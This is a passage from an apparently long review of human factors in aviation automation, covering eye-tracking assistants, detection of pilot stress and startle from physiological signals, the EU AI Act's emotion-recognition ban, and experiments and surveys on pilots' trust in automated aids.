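The pattern of glances is just as ambiguous. *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier data and found that people who trusted an automated aid's performance more scanned more randomly. Scanning also becomes more random when the tracking task is less demanding, so a computer could mistake a pilot with time to spare for one who trusts it.

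Trust and gaze also change with experience. In *Automation to Autonomy*, a preprint by Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), 75 people worked with a 70 percent reliable aid in three sessions. They came to trust its performance more and looked less at the task it supported, whether the researchers had presented it as automation or as autonomy. The preprint suggests that repeated exposure can help people calibrate their trust. But a rise in trust improves calibration only if trust was too low to begin with, and looking less at the task could equally be a sign of complacency when the aid is wrong three times in ten.

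In the slides of *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani acknowledges that error rates of about 30 percent are unrealistically high. A pilot whose warning system fails once in several years has almost no chance to learn when to check it, unlike people who see an aid fail every few minutes, so the pilot's checking might decline much further than it did in these experiments.

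Pilots can also spend too much time checking the automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on a version of the same program, with automation that could take over tasks based on a model of the pilot's workload. When the aviators could choose whether to hand over a task, they spent less time watching the automation do it than when the handover was forced. Information about the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring when it was displayed, so Vogl and colleagues recommend showing it selectively or on demand. Air-Guardian's takeovers are also forced, so a pilot might spend the next few seconds watching the computer instead of the obstacle.

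### Assistants that redirect attention

An assistant can also use gaze to decide when to point something out. In the experiment by Jei and colleagues, 25 military students and cadets each acted as a mission commander overseeing three simulated operators, whose drones searched for missiles that threatened a convoy. If a drone was destroyed, for example, and the commander did not look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds, the assistant showed a message. For other events, it changed a colour or flashed a red box. It did nothing if the commander was already looking at the relevant part of the display. Twice in each trial, the researchers called the commander away to another task so that there would be changes to catch up on.

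The participants performed significantly better with the assistant, although 88 percent of them said they had not noticed its cues. Someone who does not notice a cue cannot know that the computer is pointing something out, so the assistant seems to have helped without joint attention. This also makes it harder to explain how the cues helped. The commanders who looked longer and more often at critical areas tended to perform worse, perhaps because they were struggling to understand what they saw. An assistant that treated long looks as a sign of good monitoring would have assessed these commanders incorrectly.

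An operator who supervises several aircraft directly would need different timing. If they look at each of five aircraft for five seconds in turn, 20 seconds pass before they return to the first. With a three-second limit, most changes would trigger a cue, and the operator would be responding to flashes much of the time. Designers would have to rank the changes by urgency, and could rank them wrongly. Change blindness is also a concern in remote operations, and NASA says its researchers have worked on a machine-learning system to combat it.

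The assistant's main weakness is that it gives no alert when the commander looks in the right place but fails to notice the change, for example while thinking about something else. It could ask commanders to confirm that they saw the change, but that would add work for everyone who had.

An assistant can also direct attention to the wrong hazard. Jei and colleagues decided in advance which events mattered, so a flashing box could still distract a commander who had spotted an unlisted danger. Vibration cues leave the eyes free, but people sometimes misread their direction or meaning.

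Alerts can break a person's concentration even when they are correct. Jei and colleagues cite findings that very conspicuous cues can annoy people or make them perform worse. False alarms also make people less likely to act on the next alert. In an experiment Yamani describes, false alarms had this effect more than missed events did. Waiting three seconds before alerting avoids some unnecessary alerts, but an air taxi about to touch down on an occupied pad may not have that long.

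Outside aviation, *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) found that gaze-aware AI assistants gave more precisely targeted help and improved people's recall, but concluded that users need meaningful control over them. For example, a pilot might silence minor cues during an approach. Stasch and Mack (2023) propose that an assistant could instead use eye tracking to detect how a pilot is managing several tasks and adapt its help accordingly.

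Gaze data can also be useful after landing, when using it won't distract the pilot. *Monitoring eye movements in real flight conditions* (2020) suggests that software could flag abnormal scanning for a flight instructor to discuss with the pilot. The instructor can then ask whether the pilot took in a warning they looked at, since the eye tracker cannot record this.

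## Studies of awareness of emotion and stress

A pilot may look straight at a warning and still miss it because they are exhausted, overloaded or startled. Each condition calls for different help, and eye tracking alone cannot reliably distinguish them. Researchers have therefore tried to identify these conditions from heart, skin and brain signals, and some want the aircraft to respond to them.

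### Five states that are easy to confuse

| State | What it is | Example in the air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | How much of a person's capacity the task takes up | The pilot answers the controller while searching for a helicopter |
| Fatigue | Reduced capacity after too little sleep or too much effort | On the tenth flight of the day, the pilot reads the battery figure twice without taking it in |
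| Stress | The response of body and mind to a demand or threat | The pilot's heart races as the battery nears its reserve |
| Startle | A reflex that follows a sudden, intense stimulus | A bird hits the windscreen |
| Emotion | A feeling about something, such as fear, anger or surprise | The pilot is annoyed with the controller |

Surprise arises when events don't match expectations. It often accompanies startle, but the air taxi's unannounced turn toward another pad could surprise the pilot without startling them. A surprised pilot needs an explanation, while a startled one mainly needs a few seconds to recover.

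Startle is dangerous because it comes when the pilot has the least time to spare. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people tracked a target badly for the first two seconds after a startling stimulus and took up to ten seconds to recover. Performance on a visual matching task suffered for up to 31 seconds. According to *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, from the European Union's aviation safety regulator (EASA), such reactions can narrow attention and lead to premature or wrong actions.

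In incident reports, startle is associated with fatigue and workload. Sharma and Ganuthula (2026), in *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, searched 38,655 reports to NASA for words such as "startled", "froze" and "panic", and found them in 6.8 percent. Crews lost control of the aircraft in 7.1 percent of the reports containing these words, compared with 3.0 percent of the rest. Fatigue played a part in 4.2 percent, compared with 2.3 percent of the rest, and workload in 20.0 percent, compared with 13.5 percent.

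These differences don't show that startle caused the loss of control. People file the reports voluntarily, and someone who has lost control of an aircraft is more likely to write about panic. Emergency landings were less common in reports with startle words than in the others.

Other emotions matter to safety mainly when they change what the pilot can do. A cheerful pilot who has slept only three hours may fly less safely than an irritated one who is alert and has time to spare. A computer is therefore more useful if it detects whether the pilot can take on another task than if it names the pilot's feelings.

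### From a heartbeat to a change in the cockpit

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, from which software calculates the heart rate and how evenly the beats are spaced. Skin conductance rises as a person sweats. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The software filters out noise, cuts each recording into windows of a few seconds, and summarises each window with numbers such as the average and the count of peaks. A classifier trained on labelled examples turns these numbers into a label such as "startled". The aircraft's computer then responds, for example by postponing a routine message.

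Each step in inferring stress from sensor data can introduce errors, starting with the signal. In *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026) monitored student pilots during training. Skin conductance and skin temperature rose steadily across flights, and the students reported more exhaustion afterwards, while heart rate rose briefly at demanding moments. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret this as a build-up of fatigue, but a warm cockpit can also raise skin conductance by making people sweat. In *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) list physical effort, novelty and interaction with an instructor as other possible causes.

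Voices and faces are just as ambiguous. In *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021) note that machines can recognise facial expressions but have trouble with context. A grimace, for example, may mean that the pilot has seen a hazard or that the sun is in their eyes. Both signals can also be missed, since a microphone can pick up strain in the voice only while the pilot is talking, and sunglasses may hide part of the face from a camera.

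Labels are a second source of error because researchers cannot observe stress directly. They either ask pilots to rate their stress or assume that a task produced the intended level of stress. A classifier trained on labels based on that assumption may learn to recognise the task rather than the stress.

The computer also has little time to act on the label. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) puts the usual length of disruption from startle at about 20 seconds. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers distinguished startle from surprise best with ten seconds of data, so half the disruption could be over before the computer responded.

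Most studies classify people's emotion or stress but do not act on the result. The European project CODA, however, used predictions of air traffic controllers' mental states to adjust how much the automation did. It reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, but the system has reached only technology readiness level 2 of 9.

### Accuracy with new pilots and in real flight

A classifier that works only for the people who supplied its training data would need to be calibrated for every new pilot. Xu and colleagues measured how much this matters in a study of 35 pilots, who each flew a Cessna 172 with an instructor while wearing a commercially available chest strap and wristband. The pilots rated their workload and stress from 0 to 10 after take-off, a steep turn, a stall and the landing.

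Some people give high ratings to everything, and some manoeuvres are harder than others. The researchers removed both effects from each rating:

residual = rating − pilot's average − manoeuvre's average + overall average

Suppose a pilot's average stress rating is 4, the average for stalls is 5.3 and the overall average is 4.6. The expected rating for this pilot in a stall is then 4 + 5.3 − 4.6 = 4.7. If the pilot rates the stall 6, the residual is 1.3, which is above zero, so the stall counts as "high stress".

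Xu and colleagues scored the classifiers with macro F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are right, and recall (R) is the share of real cases it finds. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), and macro F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing between two equally common labels scores about 0.5.

The best scores were 0.85 for stress and 0.79 for workload when the same pilots supplied the training and test data. Scores were about 0.6 for pilots whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Even the higher scores are inflated, because the software cut the recordings into 30-second windows that began ten seconds apart. Neighbouring windows therefore shared two thirds of their data, and the test partly repeated the training. When the researchers held out a whole manoeuvre by the same pilot,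 the best scores fell to 0.53 for stress and 0.39 for workload, although four manoeuvres per pilot are too few for a stable result.

Other recent studies report better figures for different tasks. *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* (Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed brain recordings from pilots in a light aircraft. *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (McGuire and Moshfeghi, 2025) recorded physiological signals from pilots who worked on a tablet while someone else flew. Sharma and colleagues used a desktop simulation of cockpit tasks.

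| Study | Participants | What the classifier distinguished | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haseeb and colleagues | 17 pilots in real flight | Flying from watching | 84.6%, with a separate model for each pilot |
| McGuire and Moshfeghi | 9 commercial pilots in real flight | Errors on the tablet from other moments | 87.8%, and 86.8% for new pilots |
| Sharma and colleagues | 34 people with no flight experience | Startle from surprise | 85.7% |

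In the data that Haseeb and colleagues used, "low workload" meant watching an instructor fly, and "high workload" meant flying. Pilots move their hands and eyes more when they fly, and muscles produce electrical signals that disturb an EEG. Every pilot also watched before flying. The classifier may therefore have recognised movement, or the later part of the session, as well as workload. Its accuracy was 97 percent for one pilot but 60 percent for another.

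McGuire and Moshfeghi's result is more encouraging, because accuracy hardly fell in the air, even in spiral descents at twice normal gravity. But the heart signal was almost useless, with an accuracy of 51.5 percent, and the classifier identified errors just after the pilots made them, not the fatigue or stress that might have led to them. The EEG also used gel electrodes, which Haseeb and colleagues consider impractical for daily flying.

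Sharma and colleagues had only 17 recordings of each condition and kept a fifth of the data, about seven recordings, for testing. One more mistake would lower the accuracy by 14 percentage points. They produced startle with a loud noise and surprise by reversing the display, so the classifier might have learned to distinguish these two stimuli rather than startle and surprise themselves. Accuracy fell to 74.9 percent when the classifier also had to recognise ordinary moments.

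How well classifiers work on new people, whose data they were not trained on, varies with the task and the sensor. Basavaraju, Jungbluth and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Subject Startle Detection for Pilots on the Flight Deck Using Physiological Signals*, found no significant difference between startle classifiers for familiar and for new people, but 18 people are too few to rule one out. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* cites an EEG system that identified workload in new pilots with 82.6 percent accuracy, but that test took place in a simulator. Classifiers may work better on new pilots when they use brain signals than when they use heart rate and sweat. No study has yet compared these signals on the same pilots, task and labels with enough people to settle this.

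### Why most alarms could be false

Researchers often test classifiers on balanced data, in which half the cases show the state they want to detect. Dangerous episodes would be rare in service, so an alarm would be much more likely to be false than in those tests. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose pilots suffer dangerous stress on 100 of 100,000 flights. A detector catches 90 percent of these episodes and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other 99,900 flights. It gives 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 1.8 percent of its alarms are correct.

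If each alarm transferred control to the computer, it would take over from about 55 capable pilots for every pilot in trouble. An unexpected transfer could startle a pilot who had been calm. The detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.09 percent for half its alarms to be right.

The same arithmetic applies to McGuire and Moshfeghi's classifier, which they tested on equal numbers of errors and other moments. For new pilots, its precision of 86.8 percent and recall of 83.3 percent imply false alarms in about 13 percent of the seconds without an error. If pilots made errors in 1 percent of seconds, only about 6 percent of its alarms would be correct.

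Requiring a second sign of trouble would reduce false alarms. In the illustration, if an independent detector with the same error rates also had to raise the alarm, 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones would remain, so 24 percent of alarms would be correct. But heart rate and skin conductance aren't independent, because physical effort raises both. A better second sign would be that the pilot has stopped answering calls or let the aircraft drift off its approach path.

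Even when an alarm is usually wrong, the computer could still respond in ways that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as holding back a routine message or offering to take over the radio. It should not take control because of such an alarm alone. Automatic landing systems for incapacitated pilots act on stronger evidence, such as a passenger pressing a button.

### HAIKU's assistant for startled pilots

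HAIKU, a European Union research project, has built FOCUS, a prototype assistant that supports a startled pilot without taking control. It is for airline pilots who might one day fly alone. *FOCUS*, a 2024 paper by Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, describes the assistant's design and a first trial.

FOCUS uses light and vibration to calm the pilot. Green light on the screens and around the cockpit brightens and dims in a ten-second cycle, and the pilot breathes in time with it. A device on the wrist imitates a slow heartbeat by vibrating once a second, because earlier experiments found that a steady, slow rhythm can reduce anxiety.

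The assistant also uses an eye tracker to direct the pilot's attention. Each instrument has a score that falls while the pilot looks elsewhere and also depends on the reading's importance and rate of change. When the score drops below a threshold, a coloured box appears around the instrument, and a more urgent one follows if the pilot still doesn't look. The box should disappear once the pilot looks at the instrument.

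FOCUS could not yet detect startle, so a hidden researcher did this instead. The pilot could switch each function on or off and cancel an automatic start. A separate screen showed the pilot's heart rate and an overall attention score.

Five airline pilots tested FOCUS alone in an Airbus A320 simulator. Simulated lightning struck the aircraft on the final approach with a bang and a flash, and the automation disconnected. On average, the pilots rated their startle 7.0 out of 10 and their surprise 7.6. Three of them also flew a take-off in which loose cargo shifted and pitched the nose up, and they found this less startling.

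The pilots welcomed the assistant overall and found the attention boxes more useful than the calming functions. One pilot had missed a change in speed and appreciated the prompt. But the eye tracker sometimes failed to register that a pilot was looking at an instrument, so red boxes stayed on the screen. When several appeared at once, pilots didn't know where to look first.

The pilots didn't have enough attention to spare for the calming functions. One noticed the light and remembered to breathe deeply, but others found it hard to think about breathing while dealing with the failures. Nobody noticed the vibration during the exercise, and nobody found the heart-rate display useful. The pilots were unsure whether FOCUS reduced the effects of startle, and the trial could not establish this because it had no comparison flights without the assistant. *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding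 for aviation safety*, an entry in the EU's CORDIS database of research projects, lists the startle assistant among HAIKU's prototypes at a low level of readiness.

### What pilots read into a machine's manner

FOCUS also gives emotional cues. When it starts, an icon of two people supporting each other appears for half a second. The designers meant the icon to announce the assistant and make it seem more human. They called the icon subliminal, but all five pilots noticed it. One said it disturbed his scan of the instruments but let him "take a step back".

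A computer can detect signs of a pilot's emotional state, but it has no fear or tiredness of its own for the pilot to notice. Stowers and colleagues write that people judge sufficiently capable machines much as they judge other people, and look for human qualities that may not exist. A pilot needs to know the machine's condition, such as how reliable its battery estimate is. A voice or a light conveys this only if the designers have connected it to that condition.

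There is a good case for some of these cues. A pilot looking out of the window can still hear a voice, and an urgent tone conveys priority faster than an explanation could. Stowers and colleagues suggest that signs of empathy may make people more likely to see a machine as a teammate. Like a display, a spoken "You're busy, I'll hold this message" would let the pilot correct the system if it had misread their state.

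Cues can also make a machine seem more competent than it is. In 2002, Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Rosalind Picard tested a computer that frustrated people during a game and then responded to some of them with sympathetic text. These people chose to keep using the system for longer than those whose feelings were ignored or who could only report them. The researchers saw this as a success, which was reasonable for a game. In a cockpit, a sympathetic apology from the computer could have the same effect and keep a pilot relying on a faulty sensor.

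Current language models can produce sympathetic sentences far more fluently than that program could. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* warns that users may feel they are talking to a person, although the model does not understand its output. Pilots may also misread much simpler cues. One pilot in the FOCUS trial thought the breathing light indicated stress, although its brightness only followed a fixed cycle.

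Designers can avoid much of this risk by letting the machine's tone express urgency and uncertainty, but not concern for the pilot. A hesitant voice is informative if the computer uses it only when its estimate is uncertain. If the voice is always calm, the pilot can't learn anything about the battery from its tone, and may be reassured when there is a problem.

### The EU ban and pilots' licences

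Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as facial expressions or heartbeats. The ban exempts systems with a medical or safety purpose. An airline in the EU therefore cannot use AI and a cockpit camera to identify pilots who are unhappy with their schedules.

The Act's preamble counts surprise as an emotion, but treats pain and fatigue as physical states. It says the definition excludes, for example, systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots to prevent accidents. A detector for FOCUS would be only partly covered by the definition, because surprise is an emotion but startle is a reflex. Its makers would probably need the safety exception to detect surprise.

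The European Commission interprets that exception narrowly. Its 2025 guidelines on the ban define safety as the protection of life and health, and they exclude general monitoring of stress at work. An assistant that helps a startled pilot during an approach therefore has a much stronger claim to the exception than software that sends managers a monthly stress score. Xu and colleagues see debriefing after a flight as the most plausible early use for their sensors. A European flying school that used the sensors for debriefing might also have to show a safety purpose, since the ban covers education.

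Even lawful monitoring could worry pilots. They need a valid medical certificate to fly for a living, and fear of losing it already leads some of them to avoid doctors. A chest strap could record an irregular heartbeat that the pilot doesn't know about, and the pilot may not know who will see the recording. The detector in the illustration would also raise about 20 false alarms a year for a healthy pilot who made 400 flights, and an employer might see these as evidence of a medical problem.

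Pilots who fear how their recordings might be used may wear the sensors incorrectly or refuse them. The aircraft could process the signals on board and delete them after landing, but engineers would then be unable to measure false alarms or find out which pilots the classifier works poorly for. A possible compromise is to follow NASA's incident-reporting system, which collects sensitive accounts voluntarily and in confidence. An independent body could hold the recordings on similar terms, remove the names, and give airlines only results for large groups of pilots.

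## Experiments and surveys on trust

A pilot who is rested, calm and looking at the right display still has to decide whether to accept the computer's advice. Researchers study this decision by varying how accurate a simulated machine is and recording what people do. They also ask pilots, passengers and designers what they think of these machines. People sometimes rely on a machine they say they distrust, or ignore one they say they trust.

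### Three grounds for trust

Lee and See distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation when it isn't up to the task, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. As examples of misuse, they cite pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed an Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation fault. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Trusting a machine more than its abilities justify (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and trusting it less than they justify (distrust) can lead to disuse.

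In this account, trust matters most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. People base their trust on three kinds of information. The examples in the table are invented.

| Ground of trust | What the person goes by | Example in the air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does and how well it has done it | The battery estimate was accurate on the last 200 flights |
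| Process | How the machine works | The pilot knows that the estimate accounts for wind |
| Purpose | Why the designers built it | The designers meant the pad selector to save battery, not to handle medical emergencies |

People also infer one kind of information from another. A pilot who has seen 200 accurate battery estimates may assume that the method behind them is sound, when it may fail in very cold weather. Lee and See expect trust to be fragile if it rests on one kind of information and more stable if it rests on several. They base much of this on research on trust between people, so it needs testing with machines. Sato and colleagues found a link between trust and gaze only for trust in performance, which gives some support for keeping the kinds separate.

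In *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie apply the three grounds to remote operators. An operator who distrusts a fleet of drones may feel compelled to check the raw data from each one, which leaves less attention for everything else. They propose drawing networks of how the operator and the designer each connect facts about the system, then scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. They expect trust to be better calibrated when the two networks match. That depends on the designer being right, because if the designer forgot about sick passengers, an operator with a matching network would overlook them too.

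### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how well a person's trust matches a system's ability. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose a pad selector is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, but the pilot's trust, on a scale of 100, falls only from 80 to 75 in fog. The pilot's trust is about right on average, but its resolution is poor.

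Specificity is the degree to which trust depends on the particular part of the machine or the particular moment. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity can trust the battery estimate but doubt the aircraft's choice of landing pad. When trust has high temporal specificity, the pilot's trust in a camera falls when rain covers the lens and recovers once the lens is dry.

Lee and See report that some people's trust changes substantially with a machine's ability, while other people's hardly changes. They also describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman with an aid of constant reliability. People whose questionnaire answers suggested that they were complacent about automation detected 53.4 percent of the aid's failures, compared with 18.7 percent for the others. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, a possible explanation that Lee and See say needs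 investigation. An airline that used such a questionnaire to screen out complacent pilots might therefore reject some of those who are best at detecting failures.

### Why the right average is not enough

In a hypothetical example, a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and rejecting a wrong one always leads to the right outcome. Three pilots use the advice differently.

| The pilot accepts | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right outcomes |
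|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 80 percent, at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| 90 percent of the right advice and 30 percent of the wrong | 72 | 14 | 86 |

The random pilot's acceptance rate exactly matches the machine's reliability, but this pilot gets the worst results. The selective pilot accepts 78 recommendations, almost as many as the random pilot, and gets 18 more correct outcomes. A researcher who recorded only acceptance rates would think both pilots were well calibrated.

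Being selective isn't always better than accepting every recommendation, either. If the machine were right 95 times out of 100, the selective pilot would on average accept 85.5 right recommendations and reject 3.5 wrong ones, making 89 correct decisions. Accepting everything would give 95. With this pilot's skill at spotting errors, the two approaches do equally well when the machine is right 87.5 percent of the time. Above that, the pilot rejects more good advice than bad.

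The example also assumes that the pilot knows better whenever the machine is wrong. If fog causes both to err, rejecting the advice gains nothing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites research showing that calibration makes no difference when person and machine do well and badly in the same cases. It adds that relying on a machine can make sense even when the person would do the task better, because it frees them for something more important. An air-taxi pilot might accept a slightly worse route to keep looking for the helicopter.

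### Bad advice in the simulator

An inaccurate decision aid can leave pilots worse off than no aid. In an older experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. They were split into three groups of nine, with no decision aid, a status display that described the problem, or a command display that showed what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots who had them handled the ice worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. A pilot with a status display still has to work out a response, and may notice a discrepancy while doing so.

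In a more recent experiment, described in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people in an F-16 simulator, where each directed four uncrewed wingmen on missions against enemy air defences. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and half had little or no flying experience. A tablet showed a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each of five possible targets, and participants were meant to treat any target scoring above 80 as real rather than a decoy. They could also open each wingman's data to check the score themselves.

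Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. The advice was consistently good in one, consistently bad in another and mixed in the other two. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet as they flew. Ratings averaged 3.82 in the missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.37 in the others.

Scielzo and Lin report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation a condition accounts for after setting aside the variation due to other factors in the analysis. Differences between missions had large effects on trust (0.47), how often participants followed the advice (0.58), and how accurately they identified targets (0.54). Participants trusted and followed bad advice less, as they should have, but they still identified fewer targets correctly than with good advice, because they could distrust the advice without knowing which targets were real.

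A message also told participants whether each decision had been right. A pilot in combat may never find out and so may adjust more slowly. Scielzo and Lin work for the training company CAE, which paid for the study. They were testing a trust scale from their team's earlier research.

If one of four wingmen is faulty, a pilot with good functional specificity will keep trusting the other three. Laboratory experiments had suggested that one unreliable machine lowers trust in the whole group, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested this. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six simulated scenarios, each with four wingmen, and in four of the scenarios one wingman made errors.

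The pilots did not trust the reliable wingmen significantly less when a faulty one was present, but the faulty one added to their workload. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication. With 13 pilots, the study could have missed a modest pull-down effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fighter pilots respond as students do. Lee and See cite an earlier finding that pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did.

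*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. The National Academies conclude from reviews since 2004 that trust depends on the person, the technology and the environment. This finding is well established but helps designers little, because a feature that raises trust on average may raise it most when the machine is wrong.

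### False alarms, misses and confidence displays

Two machines with the same overall reliability can require different kinds of caution, so a pilot needs to know which mistakes a machine makes as well as how often it makes them. Suppose two traffic alert systems are each 80 percent reliable, making 20 mistakes in 100 situations. The first gives 20 false alarms but misses no conflicts, while the second misses 20 conflicts but gives no false alarms. With the first, the pilot can relax while it is silent but should check every alarm. With the second, the pilot should act on every alarm and keep watching for traffic when it is silent.

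Designers trade misses against false alarms when they set the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold catches more real conflicts but produces more false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots monitored a traffic display while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying. The researchers varied the threshold, the number of alert levels and whether the alert was visual or audible. They measured tracking as well as the response to conflicts, which matters because an alert can help a pilot find traffic and still make the flying worse. In the experiment Yamani describes, false alarms discouraged people from acting on the next alert more than misses did, so a designer who lowers the threshold for safety may lose part of the gain.

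A machine can also display its confidence in each piece of advice. In *Supporting trust calibration*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing. They argued that operators usually know only a system's overall reliability, which doesn't help them decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. Their display continually updated the system's confidence and showed how it had changed. Pilots calibrated their trust better with this display than when they knew only the overall reliability. However, the National Academies cite the study among several whose conflicting results suggest that calibrating trust isn't enough to ensure good performance.

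A confidence display is useful only if its scores match how often the machine is right. For example, about 80 percent of the recommendations marked as 80 percent certain should be right. The scores in Scielzo and Lin's bad missions did not meet this standard, because the tablet could show high confidence in a decoy. A pilot who had learned to rely on the scores would have had more reason to attack the decoy than a pilot who saw no score.

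Chancey and colleagues propose a system that responds to the operator's trust. It would use the operator's actions and gaze to estimate what they believe about the automation, and predict when those beliefs would lead to too much or too little trust. It could then change the display, draw attention to something the operator had overlooked or schedule extra training. They report no experimental results, and the system would have all the problems of measuring trust.

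Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guides pilots' attention rather than their trust. During real combat manoeuvres, pilots did other tasks while software appeared to be flying the aircraft. With the attention system on, they did better at their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The better performance is more encouraging than the extra trust, which may not have been warranted.

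### Losing and regaining trust

*Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) summarises the National Academies' view that trust builds over time when a system's output is consistently correct but drops suddenly after an error, and that an error affects trust more than a success does. After one bad choice, a system that selects landing pads may therefore need to make many good ones before the pilot trusts it as much as before.

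The National Academies report that trust ratings can split into a high group and a low group after a highly reliable machine fails, and that people's general readiness to trust does not explain the split well. If half the pilots in a squadron rate an autonomous wingman 9 out of 10 after an error and the other half rate it 3, no pilot's rating is close to the average of 6. A trainer who acted on that average would reassure pilots who already trusted the wingman too much.

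Scielzo and Lin concluded that the accuracy of the first few recommendations anchored trust for the rest of a mission. Trust stayed low in a mission where three bad recommendations came before two good ones, and stayed high in a mission where three good ones came before two bad ones. But the advice was mostly bad in the first case and mostly good in the second, which could explain the difference without any effect of order. A fair test would use equal numbers of good and bad recommendations and reverse their order. For two of the missions, the sequences in the paper's design table differ from those in its text, and only the text's version makes sense of the results.

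The researchers also found that trust started afresh with each new mission, whatever had happened in the one before. They suggest this was because the system was so unpredictable overall. If so, a wingman that had been dependable for months might have a much more lasting effect on trust, good or bad.

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour at that stage, and might not trust it less if it acted unethically. Once they considered it mature, they would probably lose trust in it for the same behaviour. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision.

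The parental attitude is risky because a new wingman's errors are also the best evidence of what it can't do. A pilot who excuses them as beginner's mistakes may keep trusting it with tasks that it will never do well. A persuasive explanation also makes calibration worse if it restores the pilot's trust before engineers have corrected the fault.

These interviews show what pilots expect to feel, but there is still little evidence of how their trust recovers in practice. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) studied trust over time in automated driving and described research on the psychology of trust calibration as scarce. Studies of drivers can suggest what to test with pilots, but pilots have to keep flying after a malfunction, when drivers could often pull over.

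### What pilots say

Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, surveyed 125 active, former and trainee commercial pilots online about two proposals. In one, a pilot rests outside the cockpit during the cruise and returns for the approach and landing. In the other, there is only one pilot for the whole flight. According to the paper, the questions covered pilots' willingness to work under each arrangement, with answers on a five-point scale, but their exact wording is not included.

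| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average acceptance, one pilot resting in cruise | 2.12 out of 5 |
| Average acceptance, one pilot throughout | 1.59 out of 5 |
| Respondents who rejected reduced crews overall | 101 of 125 (80.8 percent) |
| Correlation between trust in automation and acceptance | 0.32 |
| Correlation between age and acceptance | −0.21 |

The correlation of 0.32 between trust and acceptance corresponds to only about 10 percent of the variation and doesn't show which causes which, although Kranich and colleagues call trust a key determinant of acceptance. The written answers suggest why the link is weak. Pilots valued automation as support but not as a replacement for a colleague who cross-checks their work, especially in an emergency, so a pilot could trust every cockpit system and still object to losing that check.

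The survey found no significant link between job insecurity and acceptance, so it doesn't support the suspicion airlines might have that pilots are protecting their jobs. But its measure of job insecurity was the least consistent of its scales, so it could have missed a link. Pilots with strong views may also have been more likely to answer. The result is good evidence that many pilots oppose these plans, but weaker evidence of how many.

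Fighter pilots discuss drone wingmen in more positive terms, partly because these drones add to the formation without removing anyone from the cockpit. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Mark Jbeily, a US Navy tactics instructor, says aviators must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones. This is one officer's opinion, although TWZ reports similar comments from the Air Force and the Marine Corps. The goal is also questionable, because a drone may deserve more trust than a human at holding formation and much less at judging whether a target is civilian.

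### What passengers say

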